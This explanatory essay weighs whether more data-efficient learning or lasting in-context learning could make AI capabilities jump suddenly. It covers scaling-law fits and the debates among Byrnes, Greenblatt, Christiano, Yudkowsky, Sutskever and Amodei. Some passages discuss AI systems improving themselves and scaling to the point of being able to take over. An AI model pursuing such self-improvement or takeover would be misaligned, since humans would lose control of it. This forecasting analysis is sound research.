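# Whether in-context learning could produce a sudden capability takeoff

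## What is being asked, and how language models learn

A large language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. It becomes competent by practicing prediction. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, whereas Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million before adulthood. Yet a trained model can read one page about a notation it has never seen and use the notation correctly in its next reply.

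Training a language model takes a great deal of text, and its results last. In-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is given during a session, takes seconds, but by default the model keeps none of it after the session ends. Forecasters disagree about whether AI capabilities would rise abruptly if someone removed this trade-off, either with a training method that needs as little text as people do or by making what a model learns within a session last.

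### One programming language, learned two ways

Tarn is a made-up programming language whose oddest rule is that list numbering starts at 5. Most real languages start at 0 or 1, so a model that knows only those languages will get Tarn's numbering wrong.

Developers could put the rule into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights start out random, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI publication Transformer, explains, and each one controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the model goes through a huge body of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. If the text included many Tarn programs, the model would at first give the number 5 a low probability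 wherever a program fetches the first item of a list, and each such error would shift the weights slightly towards the rule. After enough programs, the weights would encode the rule.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further in other ways. One that matters here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing a Tarn script that runs and prints the right number, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct attempts. After the developers release the model, its weights normally stay fixed, so telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change them.

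The other way to teach Tarn is to paste its manual into the input. The model reads that lists start at 5 and writes a correct program. This is in-context learning, which means adapting to new information or examples in the input with no change to the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported in-context learning in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The researchers gave it tasks with an instruction alone, with one worked example, or with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On a set of trivia questions, its accuracy was 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. Solved trivia questions are unlikely to contain the answer to the next one, so much of the gain probably came from showing the model what sort of reply to give. In a test closer to the Tarn case, GPT-3 could use an invented word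 in a sentence after seeing a single definition. Larger models also gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

Brown and colleagues left open whether any of this is learning from scratch or recognition of patterns already seen in training. A Stanford AI Lab post favours recognition, while *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that text in the input affects the output in the same way as a small temporary change to the weights.

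FORM, a specialised language for symbolic algebra, illustrates both routes. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that on one test set, none of the models tried, which ranged from 8 billion to 756 billion weights, wrote a valid FORM program without documentation. On another set, whose problems look more like ordinary symbolic programming, the best model completed 46.9% of the tasks without documentation, presumably by drawing on its knowledge of other languages. The paper also reports results for the training route, in which an 8-billion-weight model had its weights adjusted on FORM itself. Working without documentation, that model did best on one group of tasks and on part of a second. On the remaining groups, the samples were too small to separate it from the larger models.

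The simplest way to teach a model through its context is to paste in a manual. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that lets a model browse an unfamiliar programming language's documentation by chapter, search it by meaning, run trial programs and correct its solution from the results. This process adds text to the model's context but still does not change its weights.

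The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits how long that text can be. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, perhaps three pages of prose. Transformer reports that several models now have windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. A short Tarn manual would fit easily. But the model doesn't retain the manual after the session ends, so in the next session it again treats lists as starting at 0.

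To prevent that, the system needs long-term memory, which is any means of making what a model learned in one session available in later ones. In the simplest design, the model writes a note such as "Tarn lists start at 5" to a file, and software puts the file back into the input next time. Other designs search a store of documents, keep an internal state running between sessions, or change the weights. *When Memories Get Good* proposes training models to write better notes by scoring each note on how well a fresh copy of the model performs with it. The broader aim is continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience after release without losing earlier abilities. Keeping those abilities is difficult for any method that changes weights, since training on new material tends to overwrite the old.

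Tarn's manual is short because its reader already knows what a list is. A model can learn from one page only because pretraining has supplied nearly all the background knowledge needed to understand it, just as a programmer relies on twenty years of schooling. Comparing one page with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining therefore overstates the efficiency of in-context learning, unless that pretraining is counted too.

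### Less text can mean more computation

Data efficiency, which many authors call "sample efficiency", is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. People often conflate the two, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them.

Suppose two learners end up equally good at Tarn. One reads 10,000 programs once each, and the other reads 100 programs 10,000 times each. The second learner is a hundred times more data-efficient, but it is also a hundred times less compute-efficient, because it processed a million programs' worth of text while the first processed ten thousand.

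Practical methods also use extra computation to make up for scarce text, in a less extreme form. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same data were nearly as good as fresh data, with the benefit falling off quickly after that. Developers can also train several models and average their predictions, or penalise large weights, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies such recipes on the assumption that computation is unlimited and text is scarce, because the supply of computation is growing far faster than the supply of text. It ranks the recipes by the error each would approach if computation grew without limit.

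The value of a data-efficient method therefore depends on whether data or computation is scarcer. A developer with plenty of text left to train on and a fixed number of chips has no use for a method that saves text by using more computation. Once the developer has used all the text, the same method may be the only way to keep improving its models.

### The scaling law

A scaling law puts the exchange into numbers. It is a fitted formula that predicts a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

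$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the average prediction error per token. The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives an error of 4.6. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two errors are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model or the amount of training text grows.

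Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants by recovering 240 of the data points from a published chart and repeating the fit. Their values differed from the published ones, and they traced the difference to two faults. The published exponents had been rounded, which is enough to inflate the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting procedure had also stopped before it reached the best values, which the original team confirmed.

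| Constant | 2022 fit, as printed | 2022 fit, unrounded | Corrected fit, 2024 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that scale, the 2022 constants put the error from limited text at about 0.16, and the corrected ones put it at about 0.075. The 2022 constants therefore overstate by roughly a factor of two how much additional text could improve such a model. Under the corrected fit, the best use of a given amount of computation is about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio Chinchilla used, while the 2022 constants imply about 70. The estimate of B is still imprecise,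 with a standard error more than half its value.

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's total error is about 1.97, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. According to the formula, a model trained on half the text would need about 2.4 times as many weights to reach the same error. Training computation is close to 6 × N × D, so it would rise by about 22%. With a quarter of the text, the model would need some 15 times as many weights and 3.7 times the computation. A developer can therefore make up for having less text just by making the model bigger, but the weights and computation required rise steeply.

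The formula was fitted to training runs that used transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models), trained in the ordinary way and seeing each token about once. A different learning method would have its own constants. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their β is well below one half, the best rate that theory allows for this type of training, and they urge future training approaches to raise both exponents. The formula also has no variable for what a model learns from its input, so it cannot predict how far in-context learning will go. Because L is an average over all text, it tracks performance on many tasks, but a small fall in L can accompany a large gain in one skill and none in another.

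### Takeoff, discontinuity and overhang

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its smoothness, because growth can be very fast and still follow a predictable curve, while slow growth can contain surprising jumps.

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, usually measured by how many years of ordinary progress it delivers at once. If scores on a test have been rising by 10 points a year and a new method adds 40 overnight, the discontinuity is four years. Its size depends on what is measured. A method that cut the text a model needs by 99% would be an enormous jump in data efficiency, but it might barely improve what AI systems can do if it required so much computation that nobody could run it at full scale.

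Effective compute combines computing power and better algorithms in a single measure: training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic improvements. If a developer learns to get last year's result with a tenth of the computation, it has ten times the effective compute on the same chips.

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that a new method could exploit immediately. CeSIA describes two kinds: computers available for software that does not yet exist, and data that no current algorithm can use well. Existing human writing is the candidate for the second kind, but models have already trained on a lot of it, so the overhang would have to be what they failed to learn from it.

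### Two scenarios and three positions

In scenario A, somebody finds a new training method that lets a model learn from text as efficiently as people do, and a developer uses it to train a model on all human writing. The model stores what it learns in its weights. In the scaling law, the error from limited text would fall much faster with each additional token than it does now. Nobody has published such a method.

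In scenario B the training method can stay as it is. A developer combines a model's in-context learning with a lasting memory, so that the system can keep what it learns from reading and build on it, as a researcher builds on years of notes. Both parts exist today in some form, but we don't yet know how much a model can learn in context, or how much of that a memory can keep in usable condition. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* treats very long inputs as one path towards such a system, and estimates that context lengths grow 30-fold each year. The largest windows have not grown that fast. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which an article in Transformer already calls an old flagship, held about two million tokens, and the current windows listed in that article are no longer.

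People who expect a sudden jump think either scenario could deliver years of ordinary progress in a short time, because the text and computers already exist and only the method is missing.

People who expect gradual improvement think weak versions of any such method will come first and developers will adopt each one as it becomes useful, so a final breakthrough would add little.

Those who expect efficient learning to come late think that AI will first automate much of its own research with today's data-hungry methods, and will then discover a highly data-efficient learner. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes this view and places the discovery inside a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI software, without more hardware. The efficient learner would then be a result of progress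 that was already very fast.

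## The case for a sudden jump

The case for a sudden jump rests on four premises:

1. People become experts on far less text than language models need, so a far more data-efficient way of learning is possible.
2. The text and the computers that such a method would use already exist.
3. A developer who found the method could therefore apply it to them at once.
4. The result would be a learner with the depth of a human expert and a breadth that no human has.

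If all four hold, AI capabilities could gain years of ordinary progress within months.

Different people have contributed different parts of this case. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues that the method is possible and that a developer could apply it very quickly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also argues from human learning and describes what the resulting learner would be like. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, calculated how much study the existing text would provide such a learner, although he doubts that one will arrive suddenly. For scenario B, the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) starts from models' existing ability to learn quickly within a session.

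### People as proof

Sutskever argues that evolution can explain only part of why people need so much less data than models. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that evolution may well explain vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He reasons that if people still learn those skills quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general way of learning, rather than a large stock of inherited knowledge.

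Sutskever said he has opinions about what this better way is but couldn't discuss them in public, so outsiders can't check them. He also said one possible obstacle is that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, a method that matched people's data efficiency might need too much computation for anyone to run it at full scale right away.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. The brain's design can't be very complicated, because it has to fit in the human genome, and it has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design produced farming, computers and rockets, which played no part in survival on the savannah.

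People often point out that a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles of data, but this ignores the teenager's many years of seeing and moving. In a 2026 discussion of the essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Byrnes gave a fairer version, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours of driving practice. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way. The essay's author disagreed, giving a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. Neither claim comes from an experiment.

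### Learning without new text

In 2023, Byrnes proposed that a jump could come from what he called autonomous learning, in which a system's weights keep improving as it runs, with no new data from outside. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, did this. People also learn this way. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pencils and paper will know more mathematics when they come out.

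Byrnes wrote that language models had no comparable ability. Training on the same text again soon stops helping, and he expected a model trained endlessly on its own output to break down. He thought a fast takeoff could follow if somebody got autonomous learning to work stably in a language model or a similarly general system. AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its type that anyone got to work, and it became superhuman within days. Its skill was confined to games, but a general method would presumably help in every field.

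That last step is the weakest, because a system can teach itself only if it can judge its attempts better than it can produce them. The rules of chess determine who won, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, but nothing comparable exists for judging a business plan. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has since given language models a limited form of autonomous learning, but only on tasks where a program can judge the attempts.

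Greenblatt objected in 2023 that autonomous learning has no special importance while developers still have plenty of text for ordinary training. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which you have a week to come up with a good new AI experiment. In one version, you must spend the whole week reading material picked at random from every AI paper and textbook ever written, at exactly one second per word. In the other, you can spend the week as you like, following promising leads, rereading confusing passages or just thinking. Byrnes thought it was obvious that you would get much further with the free week.

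The week of random reading resembles pretraining, in which the model doesn't choose what it reads or how long it spends on a passage. If the comparison is right, a learner that controls its own study could learn far more from the same library. Greenblatt agreed that he would choose the free week himself, but he thought that today's AI systems would still do best by spending most of their computation on predicting text. A model would first have to learn how to direct its own study, which people already know how to do.

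Byrnes also noted that you end the free week permanently better at the subject. He believes that changes to weights can achieve things that text in a context window cannot. By comparison, he says, no set of sights and sounds could give somebody a deep understanding of chemistry, from scratch, in ten minutes, and bringing in many copies of the same person wouldn't help. His argument therefore supports scenario A, in which a new method stores what it learns in the weights, and counts against scenario B.

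Byrnes returned to the point in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). His example is a transformer trained to imitate a learner that improves by changing its own weights over millions of steps. The transformer's weights stop changing when training ends, so to keep up the imitation it would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes text. He considers that impossible. One reader replied that the model can also write itself notes, such as where to look first when a certain kind of bug comes back, and that reinforcement learning can make it better at using them. The reply shows that a frozen model isn't limited to its activations, but not whether notes could ever carry something like a deep understanding of chemistry.

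### What 10 trillion tokens would amount to

Greenblatt's calculation comes from the same 2023 exchange. Suppose, he wrote, that AI systems instantly went from their current state to learning as people do, with the same efficiency, but with vastly larger memories and vastly longer lives. If each token corresponds to one second of a person's time, then 10 trillion tokens correspond to

$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{seconds}}{31{,}536{,}000\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 317{,}098\ \text{years}$$

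Reading 10 trillion tokens at one token a second, for eight hours every day, would take a person more than 950,000 years. That pace is about 45 words a minute, far slower than most people read, so the estimate leaves time for thought. Developers now use more than 10 trillion tokens to train the leading models.

Greenblatt agreed with Byrnes that if anybody ran such a training process, the takeoff would be extremely fast. Unlike Byrnes, he doesn't expect a sudden breakthrough, because he sees no particular reason for this kind of learning to advance in bigger leaps than other kinds. The number of years is a poor measure of how much would be learned, however, because human writing is very repetitive and the hundred-thousandth year of reading it would presumably teach less than the first.

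### A new kind of AI with little left to do

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that language models will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found a company and build it into a large business with no human help. He thinks somebody will eventually find a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. He expects this approach to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in zero to two years, where superintelligence means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields.

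One of the two guesses behind that forecast is about computation. Byrnes thinks a single consumer graphics chip (a gaming GPU) could run an AGI at human level and speed, and could even train it from scratch. He bases this on his view of which computations the brain performs. A participant in the 2026 discussion replied that such a system plausibly needs far more weights than a gaming GPU can hold, and that training on one might take years or decades. But the participant thought this hardly mattered for timing, because large data centres will soon be able to handle much bigger models.

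If Byrnes is right, his figure and Greenblatt's together imply that a million gaming GPUs, each running one learner at human speed, would get through 317,098 years of study in about four months. The learners would have to study separately and then merge what they had learned, which human students cannot do.

Byrnes also guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He contrasts this with the forecast *AI 2027*, in which crossing that gap takes millions of person-years. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but imitation makes it hard for them to get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner has to learn from scratch instead, so most of the research would come before anyone took notice. A system that could reach human understanding this way could probably go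 further, just as AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. Developers could also make the system larger, speed it up and copy it.

This is why Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff even if AI systems do none of the research. He cites a formula that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

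Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Many people who expect a fast takeoff think the effort will rise sharply once AI systems do the research. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low, so ordinary effort will be enough for a fast takeoff.

He considers why nobody has found the method yet. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits, but offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. These examples are weak support, because very few people were looking for a better suitcase, whereas AI companies spend billions on research. The cortex is better evidence. It works, but scientists have studied it for decades without agreeing on how, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

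But the cortex doesn't show that the final stretch of research would be short. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that developers would make early use of advantages such as size, speed and copying to compensate for whatever a system still lacked, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes replies that smooth progress needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove and that lets the system do impressive things while keeping it well short of superintelligence, and he can't think of one. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends heavily on there being no such bottleneck, but unexpected bottlenecks are common in engineering.

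### A student in every job

Byrnes's superintelligence wouldn't start out knowing everything. He pictures a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, sharing their thoughts directly. If their training had never mentioned cryptocurrency, they would read about it for a day and then understand it better than any living expert.

Sutskever describes a similar picture. He told Patel that the term AGI misleads people, because humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows fairly little but could go on to become a programmer or a doctor. After its release, the system would learn each job through a period of trial and error.

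Patel then described two ways this could lead to an explosion. The learner might become better than people at AI research and improve itself. Or copies of one model might learn every job in the economy at the same time and pool what they learned. The combined model would be superintelligent for practical purposes, even if no AI system had done any AI research. This second route is the clearest mechanism for the premise about breadth, and it works just as well if the model learned its jobs from experience instead of text. The idea was Patel's, though people often credit it to Sutskever's interview as a whole.

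Sutskever himself thought that very rapid economic growth was possible, and even likely, once companies deployed such learners widely, but that its speed was hard to predict. He said that the learner would be extremely efficient, but that the world is big and parts of it move slowly, and he expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. He also said that he now places more importance on releasing AI in steps. He therefore supports the premises about human learning and the resulting learner without predicting that everything would change at once.

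### Joining two memories

Scenario B needs no discovery about the brain. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, language models already have superhuman memory in both their weights and their context windows. Their weights hold more facts and skills than a person could acquire in several lifetimes. Leading models score above 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while experts with doctorates score around 70%. Even a context window of 128,000 tokens holds a 300-page book, and models often learn from a few examples in context about as efficiently as people do.

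Today's models can't transfer what they learn in context into their weights. The essay compares this with anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but can't form lasting new ones. They rely on diaries and whiteboards, much as models rely on stored notes and summaries. The overhang in the title is the ability that would become available if somebody connected the context to the weights.

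This version of the argument has an advantage over Byrnes's because its evidence of fast learning comes from the models themselves, so nobody has to work out how a brain learns quickly. Its weakness is that this fast learning draws on background knowledge from pretraining. The essay suggests that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, and that forming new ones may require changing the weights. Making in-context learning last might therefore preserve many small lessons without producing any deep ones.

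The benefit would probably be largest in long tasks. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the essay appeared, the best model on this measure was Claude Opus 4.5. METR allowed it up to 8 million tokens per task, 40 times its context window of 200,000 tokens. A model that works for that long has to summarise its progress repeatedly, and each summary loses information. A model that stored its experience in its weights could avoid much of this loss and carry over what it learned to the next task.

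According to the essay, the result could be a "step change in general capability" if continual learning is a key bottleneck. Transformer reports that Patel called the absence of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for reaching general intelligence and that Sutskever agreed.

But the precedent in the essay is for faster growth rather than a sudden jump. It suggests that continual learning could speed up progress as reinforcement learning did, when METR's measure went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four or five. That roughly doubles the yearly gain, from a factor of about 3.3 to about 6.3. A change of that size would still matter a great deal.

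The essay cites two experimental designs from Google researchers, Titans and Hope, which change some of their weights as they read. One commenter thought that Titans might already be capable of a crude form of continual learning, and that nobody would know because developers have trained it on the wrong material. Books and PDFs mostly contain finished work and seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. If that is the obstacle, the missing piece of scenario B is a dataset of such learning, which a rich company could buy. But companies would probably build the dataset gradually, and the models would then improve gradually too.

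### From prototype to frontier

Even a breakthrough would begin as a small experiment, so how quickly the largest developers adopted it would matter. Sutskever's account of earlier discoveries suggests that a small group could make one. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current era of AI in 2012, ran on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Sutskever thinks the field now has plenty of computers but is short of ideas. If he is right, the computers needed to exploit the right idea already exist.

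The commenter on *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* who doubted Byrnes's gaming GPU figure thinks somebody could invent a working prototype at any time, and that developers could then scale it up to the level of the leading models within a year, as they did with RLVR during 2025. The commenter also stresses that no prototype yet exists that needs only scaling, so superintelligence might still be far away. Without the breakthrough, the commenter expects larger language models to reach a hobbled kind of AGI that learns deep skills slowly and so doesn't lead quickly to takeoff.

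Other forecasters think the remaining step is smaller. By 2025, AI companies had used specialised training to bring models close to the best human level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. If companies can already do this by hand for almost any narrow field, they may only need to automate the process. They could then aim it at whatever a model fails to do, including adapting itself. Even a modest advance in continual learning would then be very valuable, because companies could use it to fix any of a model's weaknesses.

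Weak versions of continual learning would probably come first and give some warning. Seth Herd, who writes about the safety of AI systems with memory, commented on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that nobody knows how good continual learning has to be before it changes the rate of progress. He hopes limited versions will be alarming enough to prompt caution but too weak to cause a fast takeoff. But he thinks the dangerous versions could follow only a few months later.

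## The case for gradual improvement

Greenblatt expects gradual improvement, but he also believes that a far better way of learning is possible. In 2023 he told Byrnes that brains prove how inefficient current AI training is, and he guessed that machines could eventually learn far more efficiently than brains. He doubts that anybody will reach that efficiency in a single step.

### What a sudden jump would need

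Byrnes had proposed that a fast takeoff could start when somebody got autonomous learning to work in a language model. Greenblatt replied that this would require a large overhang, which would exist only after a particular series of events. Developers would have to run short of text for ordinary training. Researchers would then have to go years without thinking of a workable technique for autonomous learning. Finally, somebody would have to find a technique that works very well before anyone found one that works moderately well. In Greenblatt's example, developers then quickly scale up by a factor of 100, which is enough to produce AI systems capable of taking over.

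Greenblatt then retold Byrnes's scenario without mentioning autonomous learning. Developers scale up inefficient algorithms such as transformers, nobody thinks of anything better for years, and then somebody finds an algorithm that works very well, and the takeoff is just as fast. He concluded that the scenario is the standard argument for a fast takeoff, in which all the speed comes from one sudden, large improvement in algorithms. He saw no reason why learning methods should improve in bigger leaps than other algorithms do, and he thought the evidence on AI capabilities in general pointed against leaps of that size.

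The condition about moderately good techniques matters most. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold each year. A method that multiplied it by 100 would deliver two years of progress at once. But if researchers reached the same gain through four successive methods, each about three times as efficient as the one before, each would deliver about six months of progress. Spread over two years, the four methods would look like the ordinary trend.

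Greenblatt thought moderately good techniques for autonomous learning were already within reach. For example, developers could have a language model practise proving theorems, and it would keep improving at some kinds of mathematics without a clear limit. It would improve much more slowly than a human mathematician, and probably more slowly than a model training on good human text. He guessed that autonomous learning would need less than 100 times as much computation as ordinary training to get the same result, and perhaps only about five times as much, but he was very unsure. He thought nobody had publicly worked hard on it because collecting more text was easier.

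Developers have since widely adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards despite its limits, which supports part of the case for gradual improvement. But a moderately good technique for tasks that no program can check may be much harder to find.

Another participant in the 2023 exchange argued that even a sudden gain in ability might produce a much smaller gain in results. For example, a person might take a week to design an AI experiment with a 50% chance of success, while an AI system might take an hour to design one with a 75% chance. If each experiment then takes three weeks to run, the person's chance of success per day is 50% divided by 28 days, or about 1.8 percentage points, and the AI system's is 75% divided by 21 days, or about 3.6. The system would be only about twice as productive, even though it designed its experiment in an hour instead of a week.

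### Why worse versions usually come first

Greenblatt's reply relies on a more general argument from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will usually build it earlier. A slightly worse version of an extremely valuable technology is still very valuable, so people will pay for it and use it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff, debated the essay passage by passage with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). One passage concerns the role of investors. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for a system that could only transform the world, and to collect enormous profits for those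 six months.

The same reasoning applies to data efficiency. Cutting the text a model needs by 99% is equivalent to halving it between six and seven times. If text is scarce enough to make the full gain valuable, the first halving is valuable too. For the gain to come all at once, every developer would have to miss all the intermediate steps.

In the discussion that followed his essay, Christiano asked why a general ability to learn should be something a system either has or lacks. He expected future systems to learn radically faster than current ones, and to learn more complex things, but he thought neither speed nor complexity would be unlimited. He saw no reason why they shouldn't both increase gradually. A commenter suggested that a new algorithm can sometimes solve typical cases of a whole class of problems at least 100 times faster. Christiano said he knew of no example with significant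 economic impact, but that even one would make him more sympathetic to the case for a fast takeoff.

Gradual improvement could still be rapid. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output currently doubles about every 25 years. Annual growth would therefore rise from about 3% to 19% and then to 100%, the fastest economic change in history. Christiano also gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

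Yudkowsky objects that a technology can have a forerunner with 95% of its ideas but almost none of its effects. One of his examples is Bitcoin, since no cryptocurrency a year earlier had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also points out that a slightly worse AI system may exist without producing a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. That could easily happen to a data-efficient learner. A weak version might appear in a paper, perform worse than ordinary language models and attract no funding.

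Christiano expected people to see powerful AI coming and to invest heavily in it, and they have. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest data-centre companies commit hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending. A promising small result is therefore less likely to go unfunded than it was in 2018. But most of this money pays for running and enlarging systems of the current kind, and we can't tell from it how many people are looking for a different learning method for AI.

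### The human leap

The strongest precedent for a jump is the human species. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and people. The first increase changed little, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. The second increase was also quick by evolution's standards. If 500 million years of animal evolution were scaled to the length of AI's history since 1955, the seven million years from chimpanzee-like ancestors to modern people would last about one year.

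Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, so it could leave an easy improvement unused for a very long time. The blog post compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales shoot up overnight when it finally does. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they are unlikely to overlook an easy improvement for long.

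Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gave a more specific explanation in 2023. Evolution can change a species' genes only once a generation, whereas a brain learns throughout life. In most animals, nearly everything an individual has learned disappears when it dies. Once our ancestors could pass on skills and knowledge through imitation and language, each generation could build on what earlier ones had learned. Human abilities then began to grow at the speed of learning, which is vastly faster than evolution.

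On this account, the human leap came when people stopped losing most of what each generation learned, and AI development never had that problem. Training changes a model's weights directly, and developers keep and copy those weights. The training text also contains much of the culture that people accumulated over thousands of years. A language model therefore gets the benefit of cultural transmission in its first training run, and Pope concludes that AI has no second leap of this kind ahead.

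Pope's argument explains why human abilities rose so quickly at that point in history, but it doesn't show that current models absorb culture as well as a learner could. A chimpanzee raised in a human home never learns to read a physics textbook, so access to culture isn't enough without a brain that can use it. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both emphasise how general the human brain's abilities turned out to be. If language models resemble the chimpanzee in some important way, a better learner could still learn much more from the same text.

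Byrnes objects that models don't yet build on their own discoveries the way the mathematicians in his locked-building example do. If he is right, AI has absorbed a large amount of human culture at once but hasn't started to accumulate its own, and its equivalent of the human leap may still be ahead.

Greenblatt answered that developers can distil a model's insights into its training. They let the model work on a problem for a long time, with many attempts and extensive written reasoning. They then train it on the results that hold up, so it can later reach the same conclusions quickly and build on them when working on harder problems. Greenblatt thought this was usually fairly straightforward, although he said it might not extend to learning how to learn. Like autonomous learning in general, this method also needs a reliable way to judge the results.

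If distillation works, models can accumulate discoveries with existing methods, one round of training at a time. They can also accumulate them gradually by saving notes. In both cases, early versions would be useful even if they didn't work well, which is consistent with Christiano's argument.

### Doing without a breakthrough

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI may not need a more efficient way of learning. In *Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Patel asked him why anyone would expect human-like learning from models that need so much training. Amodei called it a puzzle that models need so much more data than people do, but guessed that it doesn't matter. A language model starts with random weights, while a person is born with a brain that evolution has already organised. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and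 human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

Amodei argued that pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning then lets it pick up what it needs for a particular job. A million tokens of context is as much as a person could read in days or weeks. He said that these existing methods "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning many AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners. He wasn't certain, but he expected the methods to get most of the way there.

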